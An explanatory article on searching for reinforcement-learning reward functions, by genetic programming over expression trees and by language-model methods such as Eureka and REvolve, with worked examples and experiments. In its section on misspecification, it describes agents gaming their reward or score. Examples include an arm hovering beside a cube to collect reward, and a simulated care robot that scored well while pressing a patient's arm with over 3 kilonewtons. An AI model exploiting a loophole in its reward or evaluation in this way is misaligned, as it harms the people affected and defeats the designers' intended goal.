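# Evolving an agent's objective from measured quantities, and checking that it is the right one

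## What does it mean to search for an agent's objective?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot arm, the positions of its joints and of the objects around it), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and the record of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward along a trajectory.

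Most algorithms count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Training then maximises the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. As *MLREF* (2026) points out, $R$ is the only part of this expression that specifies the task.

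The theory does not specify where $R$ comes from. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) notes that the algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the reward, as long as it is bounded. In practice, people write $R$ by hand, train an agent, watch what it does and revise $R$. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported this kind of trial and error, and 89% considered their final rewards sub-optimal.

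The alternative is to let a search find the formula for the reward. The designers list some measured quantities, which are numbers a program can read off the agent's situation or behaviour, such as energy used or steps taken. An evolutionary algorithm then combines these quantities into composite objectives, which are formulas that each turn several quantities into a single number used as the reward. The algorithm trains an agent on each formula, tests the agents, discards the formulas whose agents did worst, and varies those whose agents did best to produce the next batch.

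### The goal, the score and the reward

Searching for an agent's objective involves an intended goal, a fitness score and a reward, which are easy to confuse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods of reward design, gives an example with a robot arm and a cube. The intended goal, $G$, is that the arm picks up the cube and holds it at a target height for two seconds. The fitness score, $F$, is the share of test runs in which the arm succeeds, so eight successes in ten runs give 0.8. The reward, $R$, is a sum of terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. $R$ guides the agent at every step of training, and $F$ measures how well the trained agent performs.

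Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned when it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. It is useful to think of $G$, $F$ and $R$ in the same way, as rankings of possible behaviours from worse to better. Misspecification means that $F$ or $R$ ranks behaviours differently from $G$.

This can happen at either of two gaps. First, $F$ may miss part of $G$. The count of successful holds gives the same 0.8 to an arm that lifts the cube neatly and to one that sweeps everything else off the table on the way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care task in which a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the test environment. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons,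 enough to cause severe pain.

The other gap is that $R$ may lead to behaviour that $F$ or $G$ ranks low. If the term for reaching the cube is large, an arm can keep collecting it by holding its gripper beside the cube without ever lifting the cube.

A formula that makes the arm hover earns $F = 0$, so it drops out of the population. The search doesn't penalize a formula for making the arm sweep, because $G$ appears nowhere in the computation; $G$ exists only in the designers' heads and perhaps in a sentence of English. A formula that produces a sweeping arm therefore survives as easily as one that produces a careful arm, and more easily if sweeping makes the lift more reliable.

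So with a search, someone still has to specify something by hand, but it is $F$ instead of $R$. This is often an improvement, since $F$ only has to grade a finished agent and can be as crude as a yes or no at the end of each run, while $R$ has to guide an agent that is just starting to learn. But $F$ can also be hard to specify. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on agents for a racing game, assumes that no fitness function is available during the search, because success can be too vague or too complex to define as a number.

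### The reward design problem

The search has a standard mathematical statement, the reward design problem:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A_M(R))\big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $M$ is the environment without a reward: the states, the actions, and the rule by which actions change states. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes choosing a reward $R$ as completing $M$ into a full decision problem. $A$ is the learning algorithm, and $A_M(R)$ is the policy it produces when trained in $M$ on $R$. $F$ scores that policy with a single number. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training, since two runs on the same reward can produce different agents. $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of candidate rewards, meaning every formula the search could produce. "Arg max" picks out the candidates with the highest average score,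 and $R^*$ is any one of them.

The inner loop computes $A_M(R)$ by training an agent on one fixed formula. The outer loop tries different formulas from $\mathcal{R}$ and compares the results. This takes a lot of computation because you generally have to train an agent on a formula to find out how good it is. A modest search of five rounds, with ten candidates per round and a million training steps per candidate, uses fifty million steps.

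*R^2E* (2026) states that the metric $F$ serves only to select rewards, and that the learning algorithm in the inner loop neither observes it nor optimises it directly. But the outer loop does optimise $F$ over repeated rounds, so it can still favour rewards that lead agents to exploit a loophole in $F$.

$R^*$ is also the best reward only for a particular learner, environment and space of candidates. A different formula may be best if the training algorithm changes or the training run is shorter. The statement also leaves out $G$. *RDA* (2026) comes closest to including it. Its version of the problem adds a separate instruction, and the score function measures how well the agent's behaviour fits that instruction. This formally distinguishes the instruction from the score, but the search is still guided by the score.

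### Why the best reward can differ from the score

If the designers want fitness, they could reward it directly by giving the agent, at each step, a reward equal to what that step adds to $F$. Singh and colleagues call this a fitness-based reward, and they compared it with the alternatives in a world small enough to try them all.

The Hungry-Thirsty world is a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another. The two corners are chosen at random for each environment and stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating works only at the food and leaves the agent not hungry for one step. Drinking works only at the water and removes thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at each step, or after ten steps on average. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps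 on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly add to it.

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. A reward function was a table of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such tables, let agents live out their lives under each in randomly drawn environments, and averaged the fitness. The best table was this:

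| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A fitness-based reward is the same whether or not the agent is thirsty. The winning table adds a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry. Many tables beat the best fitness-based reward, and all of them had a penalty of this kind. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value was useful. Some other tables kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but led to low fitness, because they rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent didn't eat often enough. These tables are an experimental example of the gap between $R$ and $F$, which the search closed by discarding them.

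The thirst penalty helps because it gives the agent a signal at the moment it drinks. Under a fitness-based reward, the agent is rewarded for drinking only through the food it eats several moves later, and Q-learning has to pass that value back along the path. The score counts the clumsy early part of a lifetime as well as the skilled later part, so learning faster raises it considerably. The better reward compensates for the learner's limitations. According to *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, a simple fitness-based reward would also lead the agent to the fitness-maximising policy, given enough time in a stable environment, an adequate picture of the state and a learning algorithm sure to converge.

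The same paper has a more dramatic case. A simulated bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see it until it stands on it. The bird plans with a model that wrongly treats its current observation as everything there is to know. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

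$$R = \beta_1 f + \beta_2 \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took this action in this state. The $c$ term pays for doing what the bird hasn't done lately. With the fitness-based reward ($\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0$) the bird ate 1.09 worms on average in 10,000 steps, because it usually got stuck waiting where the model predicted food. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward found had $\beta_1 = 0.147$ and $\beta_2 = 0.989$, and its bird ate 408.7. Someone who saw only that formula might well guess that the designers wanted an explorer with a mild interest in worms.

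In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested how far the advantage depends on the learner's limits. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With zero steps, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. With eight or more, the fitness-based reward already produced optimal behaviour. In between, a reward chosen by search helped greatly, and in some cases did at least as well as the fitness-based reward did with two more steps of planning. They conjecture that the pattern is general, and that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own.

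Each depth had its own search, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reward found for a shallow planner would work in a deep one. It might work poorly, because the exploration term in the worm formula is a permanent part of the objective, and a more capable agent would presumably pursue it more effectively, whether or not it still needed help exploring.

The link between reward and score can be even looser. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, evolved rewards for the video game Pong. Each reward assigned a 0 or a 1 to each of three regions where the ball might be. For one of their scores, which counted points lost, the reward that survived was zero in all three regions. An agent with that reward loses because it learns nothing.

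### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward so that the agent learns faster, and it is much older than automated search. The danger is that the extra terms change what the agent ends up doing. If every step towards a target earns a bonus and steps away carry no penalty, an agent can keep collecting the bonus by going round in circles.

There is a form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to its reward

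$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a term of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is a cancellation. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the discounted sum of the added terms begins

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots$$

The potential of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

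Circling no longer gives the agent an advantage either. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two neighbouring cells with potentials 2 and 3, the added reward is 0.97 for stepping up and −1.02 for stepping back. The round trip totals about −0.04 after discounting, exactly the same as standing still in the lower cell for two steps. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or a positive linear transformation may lead to a worse policy in some environment.

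This safe form of shaping is too weak to do the job of an evolved objective. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The shaping therefore gives the agent a head start, but its effect fades with further learning. The hungry bird needs a lasting reason to explore, and Singh and colleagues argue that no shaping term can supply one. They make a similar point about another of their worlds, where food comes in boxes but every box stays empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward there favours opening boxes from the start, so the agent is already skilled at it when food arrives. A shaping bonus for opening boxes would help only if it lasted until then.

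Evolved objectives therefore tend to lack the guarantee. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as a reward that defines a new problem, easier to solve than the original and with a closely related solution. One then has to check how closely the two solutions are related. Hand-written rewards often lack the guarantee too. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping terms that do not provide it.

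### Formulas as trees

An evolutionary algorithm needs to store formulas in a way that lets it take them apart. The usual device is an expression tree, a formula laid out as a tree with measured quantities and constants at its ends, the leaves, and operators such as + and × at its branching points. The worm formula, with its best weights, looks like this:

```
              +
           /     \
        ×           ×
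      /   \       /   \
  0.147    f  0.989     −
                      /   \
                     1     ÷
                         /   \
                        1     c
```

A program calculates the reward from the leaves upwards. Suppose the bird is hungry ($f = 0$) and last took this action in this place four steps ago ($c = 4$). The division gives 0.25, the subtraction 0.75 and the multiplication on the right about 0.742. The left branch gives 0, so the reward is 0.742. If the bird had just eaten, the reward would be 0.889.

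Every branch of the tree is itself a formula that yields a number, so a program can replace the branch that computes $1 - 1/c$ with one from another tree and still have a reward an agent can train on. Singh and colleagues tried each of their 3,240 tables, but trees can grow, and the number of possible formulas grows with them much too fast to try each one. Genetic programming searches this larger space by replacing branches in this way.

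## How does genetic programming build an objective from measurements?

A common use of genetic programming is symbolic regression, the search for an expression that fits a set of data accurately and compactly (*TinyverseGP*, 2025). The program can score each formula quickly by comparing its output with the data. A reward formula has no such data to fit, because nobody knows what number the ideal reward would give at each step. The search therefore has to judge each formula by the agent it produces.

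### The algorithm step by step

The designers begin by choosing the measured quantities and the operators, and the program draws the constants at random. The choice of quantities limits what the search can find. For example, if the designers don't include a measurement of how close a warehouse cart passes to people, a formula can penalise near misses only through another quantity that correlates with them.

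The choice of operators matters too. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis (Gulčíková, 2025), uses the four arithmetic operations, negation and exponentiation. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) uses a longer list that includes sines and cosines, maximum and minimum, and a gate that outputs one of two inputs depending on the sign of a third. A formula with a gate can switch between two rewards, such as one for when a battery is full and another for when it is low.

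Next, the program creates a population of random trees. Gulčíková used a common mixture in which some trees fill every branch down to a set depth, while others may stop early. The population therefore starts with formulas of many shapes, most of which make no sense as objectives.

The inner loop then trains an agent on each formula, and the outer loop gives each formula the fitness score $F$ of its agent. $F$ has to be independent of the formula, because if $F$ were the reward the agent collected under its own formula, a formula could outscore the others just by adding a thousand to every reward.

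Formulas with high scores are more likely to become parents. A popular way to choose parents is tournament selection. For each parent it needs, the program draws a few formulas at random and takes the best of them. Larger tournaments favour high-scoring formulas more strongly. In 500 tournaments of size five, drawn from a population of 500, the best formula wins about five times on average, and a formula in the middle of the ranking wins 0.3 times. With tournaments of size two, those averages are about two and one. Giving weaker formulas a chance is worthwhile because they may contain a useful branch.

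Crossover and mutation turn parents into new formulas. Subtree crossover swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other. Subtree mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. Crossover only rearranges what the population already contains, so the search relies on mutation to introduce new constants and bring back quantities that have dropped out. Many searches also copy the best formula unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

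The new formulas then replace the old ones and the cycle starts again. It stops after a fixed number of generations or evaluations, or when the scores no longer improve.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a warehouse wants an objective for a delivery cart. For each hour of work, a program can measure the number of deliveries $d$, the energy used $e$ and the number of collisions $c$. For simplicity, the cart receives its reward once, at the end of the hour. Each collision ruins one parcel, and $F$ is the number of undamaged parcels that the trained cart delivers in a test hour.

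Tournament selection has picked $d - 0.1e$ and $d/(1+c)$ as parents. Crossover cuts the leaf $e$ out of one and puts the branch $1 + c$ from the other in its place:

```
    parent              parent               child

      −                   ÷                    −
    /   \               /   \                /   \
   d     ×             d     +              d     ×
        / \                 / \                  / \
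     0.1   e               1   c              0.1   +

/ \

1   c
```

The child is $d - 0.1(1+c)$. Because crossover is a swap, it also puts $e$ where $1 + c$ was, which gives a sibling, $d/e$. Mutation then replaces the constant 0.1 in a copy of $d - 0.1(1+c)$ with a new random constant, 2, which gives $d - 2(1+c)$.

Suppose also that the cart can learn only four ways of working. In an hour, a hurried cart makes 20 deliveries, uses 55 units of energy and has 6 collisions. A brisk cart makes 19 deliveries, uses 50 units and has 1 collision. A careful cart makes 16 deliveries, uses 40 units and has no collisions. A parked cart does nothing. After training, the cart works in whichever way its formula rewards most. All numbers here, including the fitness scores in the last column, are invented.

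| Formula | Reward if hurried | Reward if brisk | Reward if careful | Reward if parked | Behaviour learned | $F$ (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d - 0.1e$ (parent) | 14.5 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 0 | hurried | 14 |
| $d/(1+c)$ (parent) | 2.9 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 0 | careful | 16 |
| $d - 0.1(1+c)$ (child) | 19.3 | 18.8 | 15.9 | −0.1 | hurried | 14 |
| $d/e$ (sibling) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1 | parked | 0 |
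| $d - 2(1+c)$ (mutant) | 6.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 | brisk | 18 |

The formula $d - 0.1e$ ignores collisions, so the cart hurries. Under $d/(1+c)$, a single collision halves the reward, so the cart gives up three deliveries to avoid a collision. The child formula has a term for collisions, but its constant, 0.1, comes from the energy term, where it multiplied values around 50. With only a handful of collisions, 0.1 is too small to change the cart's behaviour, and the child does no better than its worse parent. After the mutation, each collision subtracts as much reward as two deliveries add, and the cart settles on brisk work.

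In the next generation, $d - 2(1+c)$ is likely to be a parent, and $d/e$ is likely to disappear. The best formula no longer contains energy. $F$ doesn't count energy, so selection didn't favor keeping it in the formula. If the warehouse's operators care about the electricity bill, the designers have to include energy use in $F$.

### Protected division

The parked cart earned a reward of 1 from $d/e$, although $0/0$ is undefined. The 1 comes from protected division, a version of division that always returns a number. Genetic programming needs it because crossover can make any branch a divisor, and a division error would stop the training run.

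There are several ways to protect a division, and the choice can determine whether a formula rewards a cart more for working or for parking. Sheikh and colleagues' code returns 1 whenever the result would be infinite or undefined, which is the rule in the table. Gulčíková's code divides by the absolute value of the denominator plus a small constant. With her rule, the parked cart earns 0, careful driving is the best behaviour under $d/e$, and the formula's fitness rises from 0 to 16.

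Because Gulčíková's rule takes the absolute value of the denominator, dividing by −2 gives almost the same result as dividing by 2. Someone who reads the finished formula as ordinary arithmetic will get the sign wrong whenever a denominator is negative, as quantities such as angles and velocities often are.

### Bloat

Trees also tend to grow over the generations without their scores improving, which researchers call bloat. One common explanation is that useless branches protect a formula from harmful changes. Suppose the search has produced

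$$d - 2(1+c) + 0 \times (e + c)$$

The last term is always zero, so this objective is the same as $d - 2(1+c)$. The padded version's tree has 13 points where crossover or mutation can cut, and 3 of them lie inside the useless bracket. A change at any of those 3 doesn't affect the objective's value. If most changes to a good formula make it worse, a padded formula will have more children as good as itself than an unpadded one will, so padding spreads.

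In symbolic regression, bloat wastes time mainly because long formulas take longer to evaluate. When the formula is a reward, training takes so much longer than evaluating the formula that its length hardly affects the total time. But bloat still wastes time, because a child needs a full training run even if it differs from its parent only in a part of the formula that has no effect. Bloat also makes the finished objective harder for people to read.

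The simplest way to keep trees small is to limit their depth. Gulčíková allowed 17 layers, as John Koza recommended in his 1992 book on genetic programming. This limit is loose, since a full tree of two-input operators at that depth has 131,072 leaves. Sheikh and colleagues allowed three layers of operators, enough for eight leaves if every operator takes two inputs, though some of theirs take more. Other searches subtract a penalty for length from the fitness score, or use a mutation that replaces a whole tree with one of its own branches.

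Gulčíková found that evolved formulas often contain deep branches that work out to a constant. These branches look like padding, and in the warehouse they make no difference, because every run lasts an hour and ends in one reward. But if the agent receives its reward at every step and the run can end early, deleting such a branch would change the objective, because a positive constant encourages the agent to keep the run going and a negative one encourages it to finish sooner.

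### The cost of a generation

Training takes up most of the search's computation. One of Gulčíková's standard settings was a population of 500 over 15 generations, or 7,500 evaluations. To make this feasible, she shortened the training runs to 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for her finished agents. One run of the search could still take as many as 750 million steps.

Shorter runs favour formulas that give an agent a quick start. If agents are tested after 100,000 steps, a formula that leads to better behaviour later may be discarded before that behaviour appears. Training is also random, so a single run per formula gives a noisy score, and some formulas will survive by luck.

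### The Hungry-Thirsty world

This method dates from 2010, when Niekum published early results in his two-page paper and Niekum, Barto and Spector reported further experiments in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. They reused the Hungry-Thirsty world, where Singh and colleagues had tried 3,240 reward tables one after another.

Their algorithm, PushGP, evolves programs in a language called Push. Spector explains in *Genetic Programming with Push* that programs in this language pass data through stacks rather than through the syntax. The operator + takes the top two numbers off a stack and puts their sum on top. The formula $d - 0.1e$ becomes the sequence "$d$, 0.1, $e$, ×, −". An operator does nothing if the stack has too few numbers, so any reshuffled sequence still runs. The experiment used only floating-point numbers. W. Langdon comments in his bibliography of the field that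 this made it much like ordinary genetic programming with trees.

Niekum first gave the search the same two variables that Singh and colleagues had used, hunger and thirst. The evolved reward led to higher fitness than the best table. The tables could only contain numbers from a fixed grid, while evolution could use any constant, which is an advantage in a world where only a narrow range of thirst penalties is useful.

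He then added the agent's horizontal and vertical position as variables, which makes the space of formulas much larger. This search lagged behind the two-variable search for about ten generations, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward. Position presumably helps because food and water are always in corners, so a formula can reward the agent for going to corners and leaving the middle of the grid. The agent still can't use position alone to work out which corner has the food, because that changes from one environment to the next.

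In two further runs, Niekum added two or four distractor variables, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Progress slowed relatively little, so designers can probably include some measurements that turn out to be irrelevant. But random numbers are easy to eliminate because they have no connection with success. The experiment didn't include a misleading measurement, one that rises with the fitness score during the search but has nothing to do with the intended goal. Such a measurement would be much harder to eliminate.

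Langdon describes the gain from evolved rewards as slight, though statistically significant, in an unchanging world, and as larger in changing worlds and for agents with short lives. Niekum and colleagues themselves say reward search should be most useful for changing worlds, short lifetimes and families of varied environments. This fits the earlier experiments, in which a better reward compensated for a learner's limits.

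In *Evolutionary approach of reward function for reinforcement learning using genetic programming* (2011), Sumino, Mutoh and Kato evolved rewards for finding a route through a world of tiles. They report that the evolved rewards led to better behaviour than a reward built from human rules of thumb.

### LISR

These early studies used small worlds. In 2020, Sheikh and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with a method called Learned Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards (LISR). The reward trees it evolves are only half of the system.

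LISR has a population of 50 learners. In the main experiments, half of them are symbolic-reward learners. Each has a neural network as its policy and a tree that turns observations into a reward, and it trains the network by standard reinforcement learning to collect more of that reward. The other half don't use a reward during training. Instead, an evolutionary algorithm randomly changes the weights of their networks, recombines them and keeps the networks that score best. Every learner's fitness score is the total reward from the environment over a whole run, which is available only when the run ends. All 50 put their experience into a shared memory, so symbolic-reward learners can also learn from the evolved networks' moves. At the end of each generation, LISR picks the best policy in the whole population.

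In their main test, Sheikh and colleagues trained four simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Swimmer), each with five random seeds for 150 million frames. LISR did much better than evolved networks alone on all but Swimmer, where the evolved networks learned slightly faster. A population of only symbolic-reward learners did poorly on all four. It did slightly better on three of them than Curiosity, a rival method in which neural networks generate the extra reward, but Curiosity failed to learn an effective policy on any of the four.

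LISR's success on MuJoCo therefore isn't due to the formulas alone. The symbolic-reward learners clearly helped, since the mixed population beat pure evolution, but it is less clear how. Their formulas may have been good objectives, or the learners may have helped mainly by trying different actions and adding them to the shared memory. A comparison with learners trained on random, unselected trees would help separate these explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

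Simpler tasks give better evidence for the formulas themselves. In PixelCopter and Catcher, two small video games, the symbolic-reward learners reached the maximum score without help, using evolved formulas of at most three layers.

Sheikh and colleagues also compared LISR with IMPALA, an established learning system, in a football simulator. IMPALA received an additional reward for moving the ball towards the goal, while LISR received only the total for each run. Both learned to score into an empty goal. With three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, IMPALA did better, but LISR remained competitive.

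The published algorithm also differs from the basic scheme in having no explicit step that resets a policy and trains it from scratch when the tree changes. A tree's score would then partly reflect what the policy learned under earlier trees, and the shared memory makes it even harder to tell how much of the score is due to the tree itself. Skipping the reset would, however, save a lot of computation. Despite any such saving, Sheikh and colleagues describe the method as less sample-efficient than established algorithms, and they identify the search for a good reward as the main bottleneck. The formulas are compact. One from PixelCopter needs 22 operations, although they do not go so far as to call it interpretable.

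### Shaping terms for CartPole

Gulčíková tests evolved formulas more directly, because all her agents learn by reinforcement and only the reward differs. Her task was CartPole, a standard exercise where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, up to 500 steps, but the run ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its stretch of track. The formulas' leaves were the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$, the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, and random constants. She added the evolved formula to the reward of 1 as a shaping term and didn't restrict it to the safe, potential-based form.

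Her fitness score for a formula $f$ was

$$F(f) = \sum_t R_t - \lambda_1 P_{\text{range}}(f) - \lambda_2 P_{\text{const}}(f)$$

The sum is the total reward over the short training run, which she tracked using the length of the agent's episodes. $P_{\text{range}}$ penalises a formula whose values fall outside the interval from 0 to 1 on a sample of states, and $P_{\text{const}}$ penalises one that gives nearly the same value everywhere. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the penalties. She chose this score after trying several others, so some of the trial and error that usually goes into designing $R$ went into designing $F$ instead.

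Before the main experiment, she tried 72 settings of the search. With the number of evaluations held fixed, 500 formulas over 15 generations did better than 250 over 30. Tournaments of two did clearly worse than tournaments of five or seven. The differences between mutation rates were small and the results overlapped.

The main experiment compared four rewards: no shaping, a hand-written term, the best of 75,000 random formulas and the best evolved formula. The hand-written term was

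$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\left|\frac{\theta}{0.2095}\right| + \left|\frac{x}{2.4}\right|\right)$$

which is 1 when the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle, and falls to 0 when both reach their limits. The random formulas are an important comparison. A search that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the best will probably find something useful even without crossover and mutation, and the random baseline shows how much of the result this accounts for.

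The effect of the shaping terms depended on the learning algorithm. With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, the evolved term brought the agent to full-length runs within about 20,000 steps, roughly 15 times faster than with no shaping. The hand-written and random terms also helped, but with the random term the agent sometimes got worse again after mastering the task. With Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a neural version of Q-learning that reuses stored experience, all three terms were about equally good.

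So the 15-fold figure compares an evolved term with no term, for one of two algorithms. Compared with the random formulas, the evolved ones gave greater stability with PPO and almost no advantage with DQN. Gulčíková matched the random search to the 75,000 evaluations of her tuning experiments, which used ten runs of each setting, but she says that the final search used twenty. If the population and the number of generations stayed the same, evolution had up to twice as many evaluations as the random search. CartPole is also an easy task in which good shaping terms seem to be common, and she calls for tests in harder environments.

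One of her aims was to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent masters the task and then loses the skill as training continues. The final fitness score doesn't measure forgetting separately, so a collapse affects the score only by lowering the total. In her example of forgetting without shaping, the sharpest drops came at around 200,000 and 240,000 steps, well after the search's short runs would have ended. She reports that differences in forgetting were still visible in the short runs, but the search couldn't select against a collapse that came later.

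She then tested whether an evolved term still worked when the physics changed. The term was

$$\theta\,(\theta - \omega - \omega) = \theta^2 - 2\theta\omega$$

The $\theta^2$ part rewards the pole for leaning, but within the permitted tilt it never exceeds 0.044, compared with the reward of 1 for each step. The rest, $-2\theta\omega$, is positive when the pole is swinging back towards upright and negative when it is falling away. Since $\omega$ is the rate at which $\theta$ changes, $-2\theta\omega$ is the rate at which $\theta^2$ is shrinking. Over a run, these gains and losses nearly cancel, and what remains depends on the tilt at the start and at the end. This is close to potential-based shaping with a potential that is highest when the pole is upright. Evolution produced something near this safe form, although the search did not require it. The value of the whole formula also often falls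 below 0, so the penalty on range discouraged such formulas without excluding them.

Gulčíková made seven variants of CartPole with a shorter or longer pole, a lighter or heavier pole, a heavier cart, and gravity halved or doubled. In each one she trained a new PPO agent from scratch with the already evolved formula, to test whether the objective transferred rather than the skill. Without shaping, the agents failed to learn with the short pole and in low gravity. With the evolved term, they learned stably in all seven variants and in the original, in some cases 20 to 30 times faster than without it. The formula contains only the pole's angle and its rate of change, and bringing the pole back upright is useful whatever the pole weighs. The hand-written term might well have transferred too, but she compared the evolved term only with no shaping. In 2026, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues proposed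 building this kind of test into the search by adjusting a shaped reward using scores from separate validation environments.

### Blind changes

Crossover and mutation change a formula without any information about why it did badly. In the warehouse, the search uses only the score of 14 for $d - 0.1(1+c)$, with no information that the cart had six collisions or that the constant was too small to prevent them, so it reaches the constant 2 only by chance. *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes evolutionary methods in general for treating the reward as a black box and missing how its structure affects performance.

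The problem gets worse when the reward is a program instead of a formula. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, say that naive operators such as subtree crossover frequently produce invalid syntax or incoherent reward programs. With protected arithmetic the syntax is always valid, but incoherence is still common, as when a constant suited to energy multiplies collisions. A person would notice this mismatch from the variable names. Bolouri and colleagues replace the naive operators with a language model that writes the changes.

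## What changes when language models write the candidate objectives?

A language model can replace crossover and mutation. Its prompt contains an English description of the task, information about the environment (often its source code) and, after the first round, results from earlier rounds. The model then writes new reward functions, usually in Python. The rest of the search stays the same, so the agents' scores on $F$ still decide which functions influence the next round.

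Because the candidates are programs, they can contain conditions and intermediate calculations as well as arithmetic. Designers often don't have to list the measured quantities, because the language model can pick variables from the environment's code.

The task description also brings the intended goal $G$ into the search, at least as a sentence. Given the prompt "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker", a language model will tend to write terms for reaching, lifting and holding, whereas crossover would combine the same variables at random. But the description only affects which candidates enter the search, and the search still selects among them by $F$. A term that serves $G$ without raising $F$ can therefore disappear in a later round, as the energy term did in the warehouse.

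Current language models rarely write a nonsensical reward. In some experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a program checked before training whether each candidate gave more reward to an expert's demonstration than to random movement. It rejected none of the roughly 600 candidates that Claude Opus 5 wrote.

### Eureka

Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) set the pattern for this kind of search. In each of five rounds, a language model writes 16 reward functions and the program trains an agent on each. The next prompt includes the function with the highest $F$ and a "reward reflection", which summarises how the value of each reward component changed during training.

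*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one round of Eureka, with eight candidate reward functions, on a task where a simulated robot arm presses a button. One agent trained on each function for a million steps. The best agent succeeded in 89% of its test runs and the worst in none. The language model then revised the best agent's reward function using the training record of its components, which included terms for reaching the button and pressing it.

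The reflection supplies information that crossover and mutation lack. For the warehouse formula $d - 0.1(1+c)$, a reflection would list 20 for the delivery term and −0.7 for the collision term. A language model can infer from these figures that the penalty is too small to matter and immediately raise the 0.1 coefficient.

Each new Eureka prompt, however, contains only the best function from the previous round. If every candidate in round four is worse than the best one from round three, round five still starts from the best of round four. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that Eureka is a greedy search rather than an evolutionary algorithm, because it keeps no population and never combines two parents. They expect it to settle too early on one kind of reward and to waste the training runs of the candidates it discards.

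### Keeping more than one good formula

REvolve keeps several separate populations, called islands. To make a new function, the program picks an island, favouring those with a high average score, then picks parents from it, favouring those with high scores. The language model either changes one component of a single parent or combines the best components of two. The new function joins the island if its score is at least the island's average. Requiring it to beat the island's best function would raise scores faster but leave less variety. Functions occasionally move between islands, so a useful component can spread without every population becoming the same.

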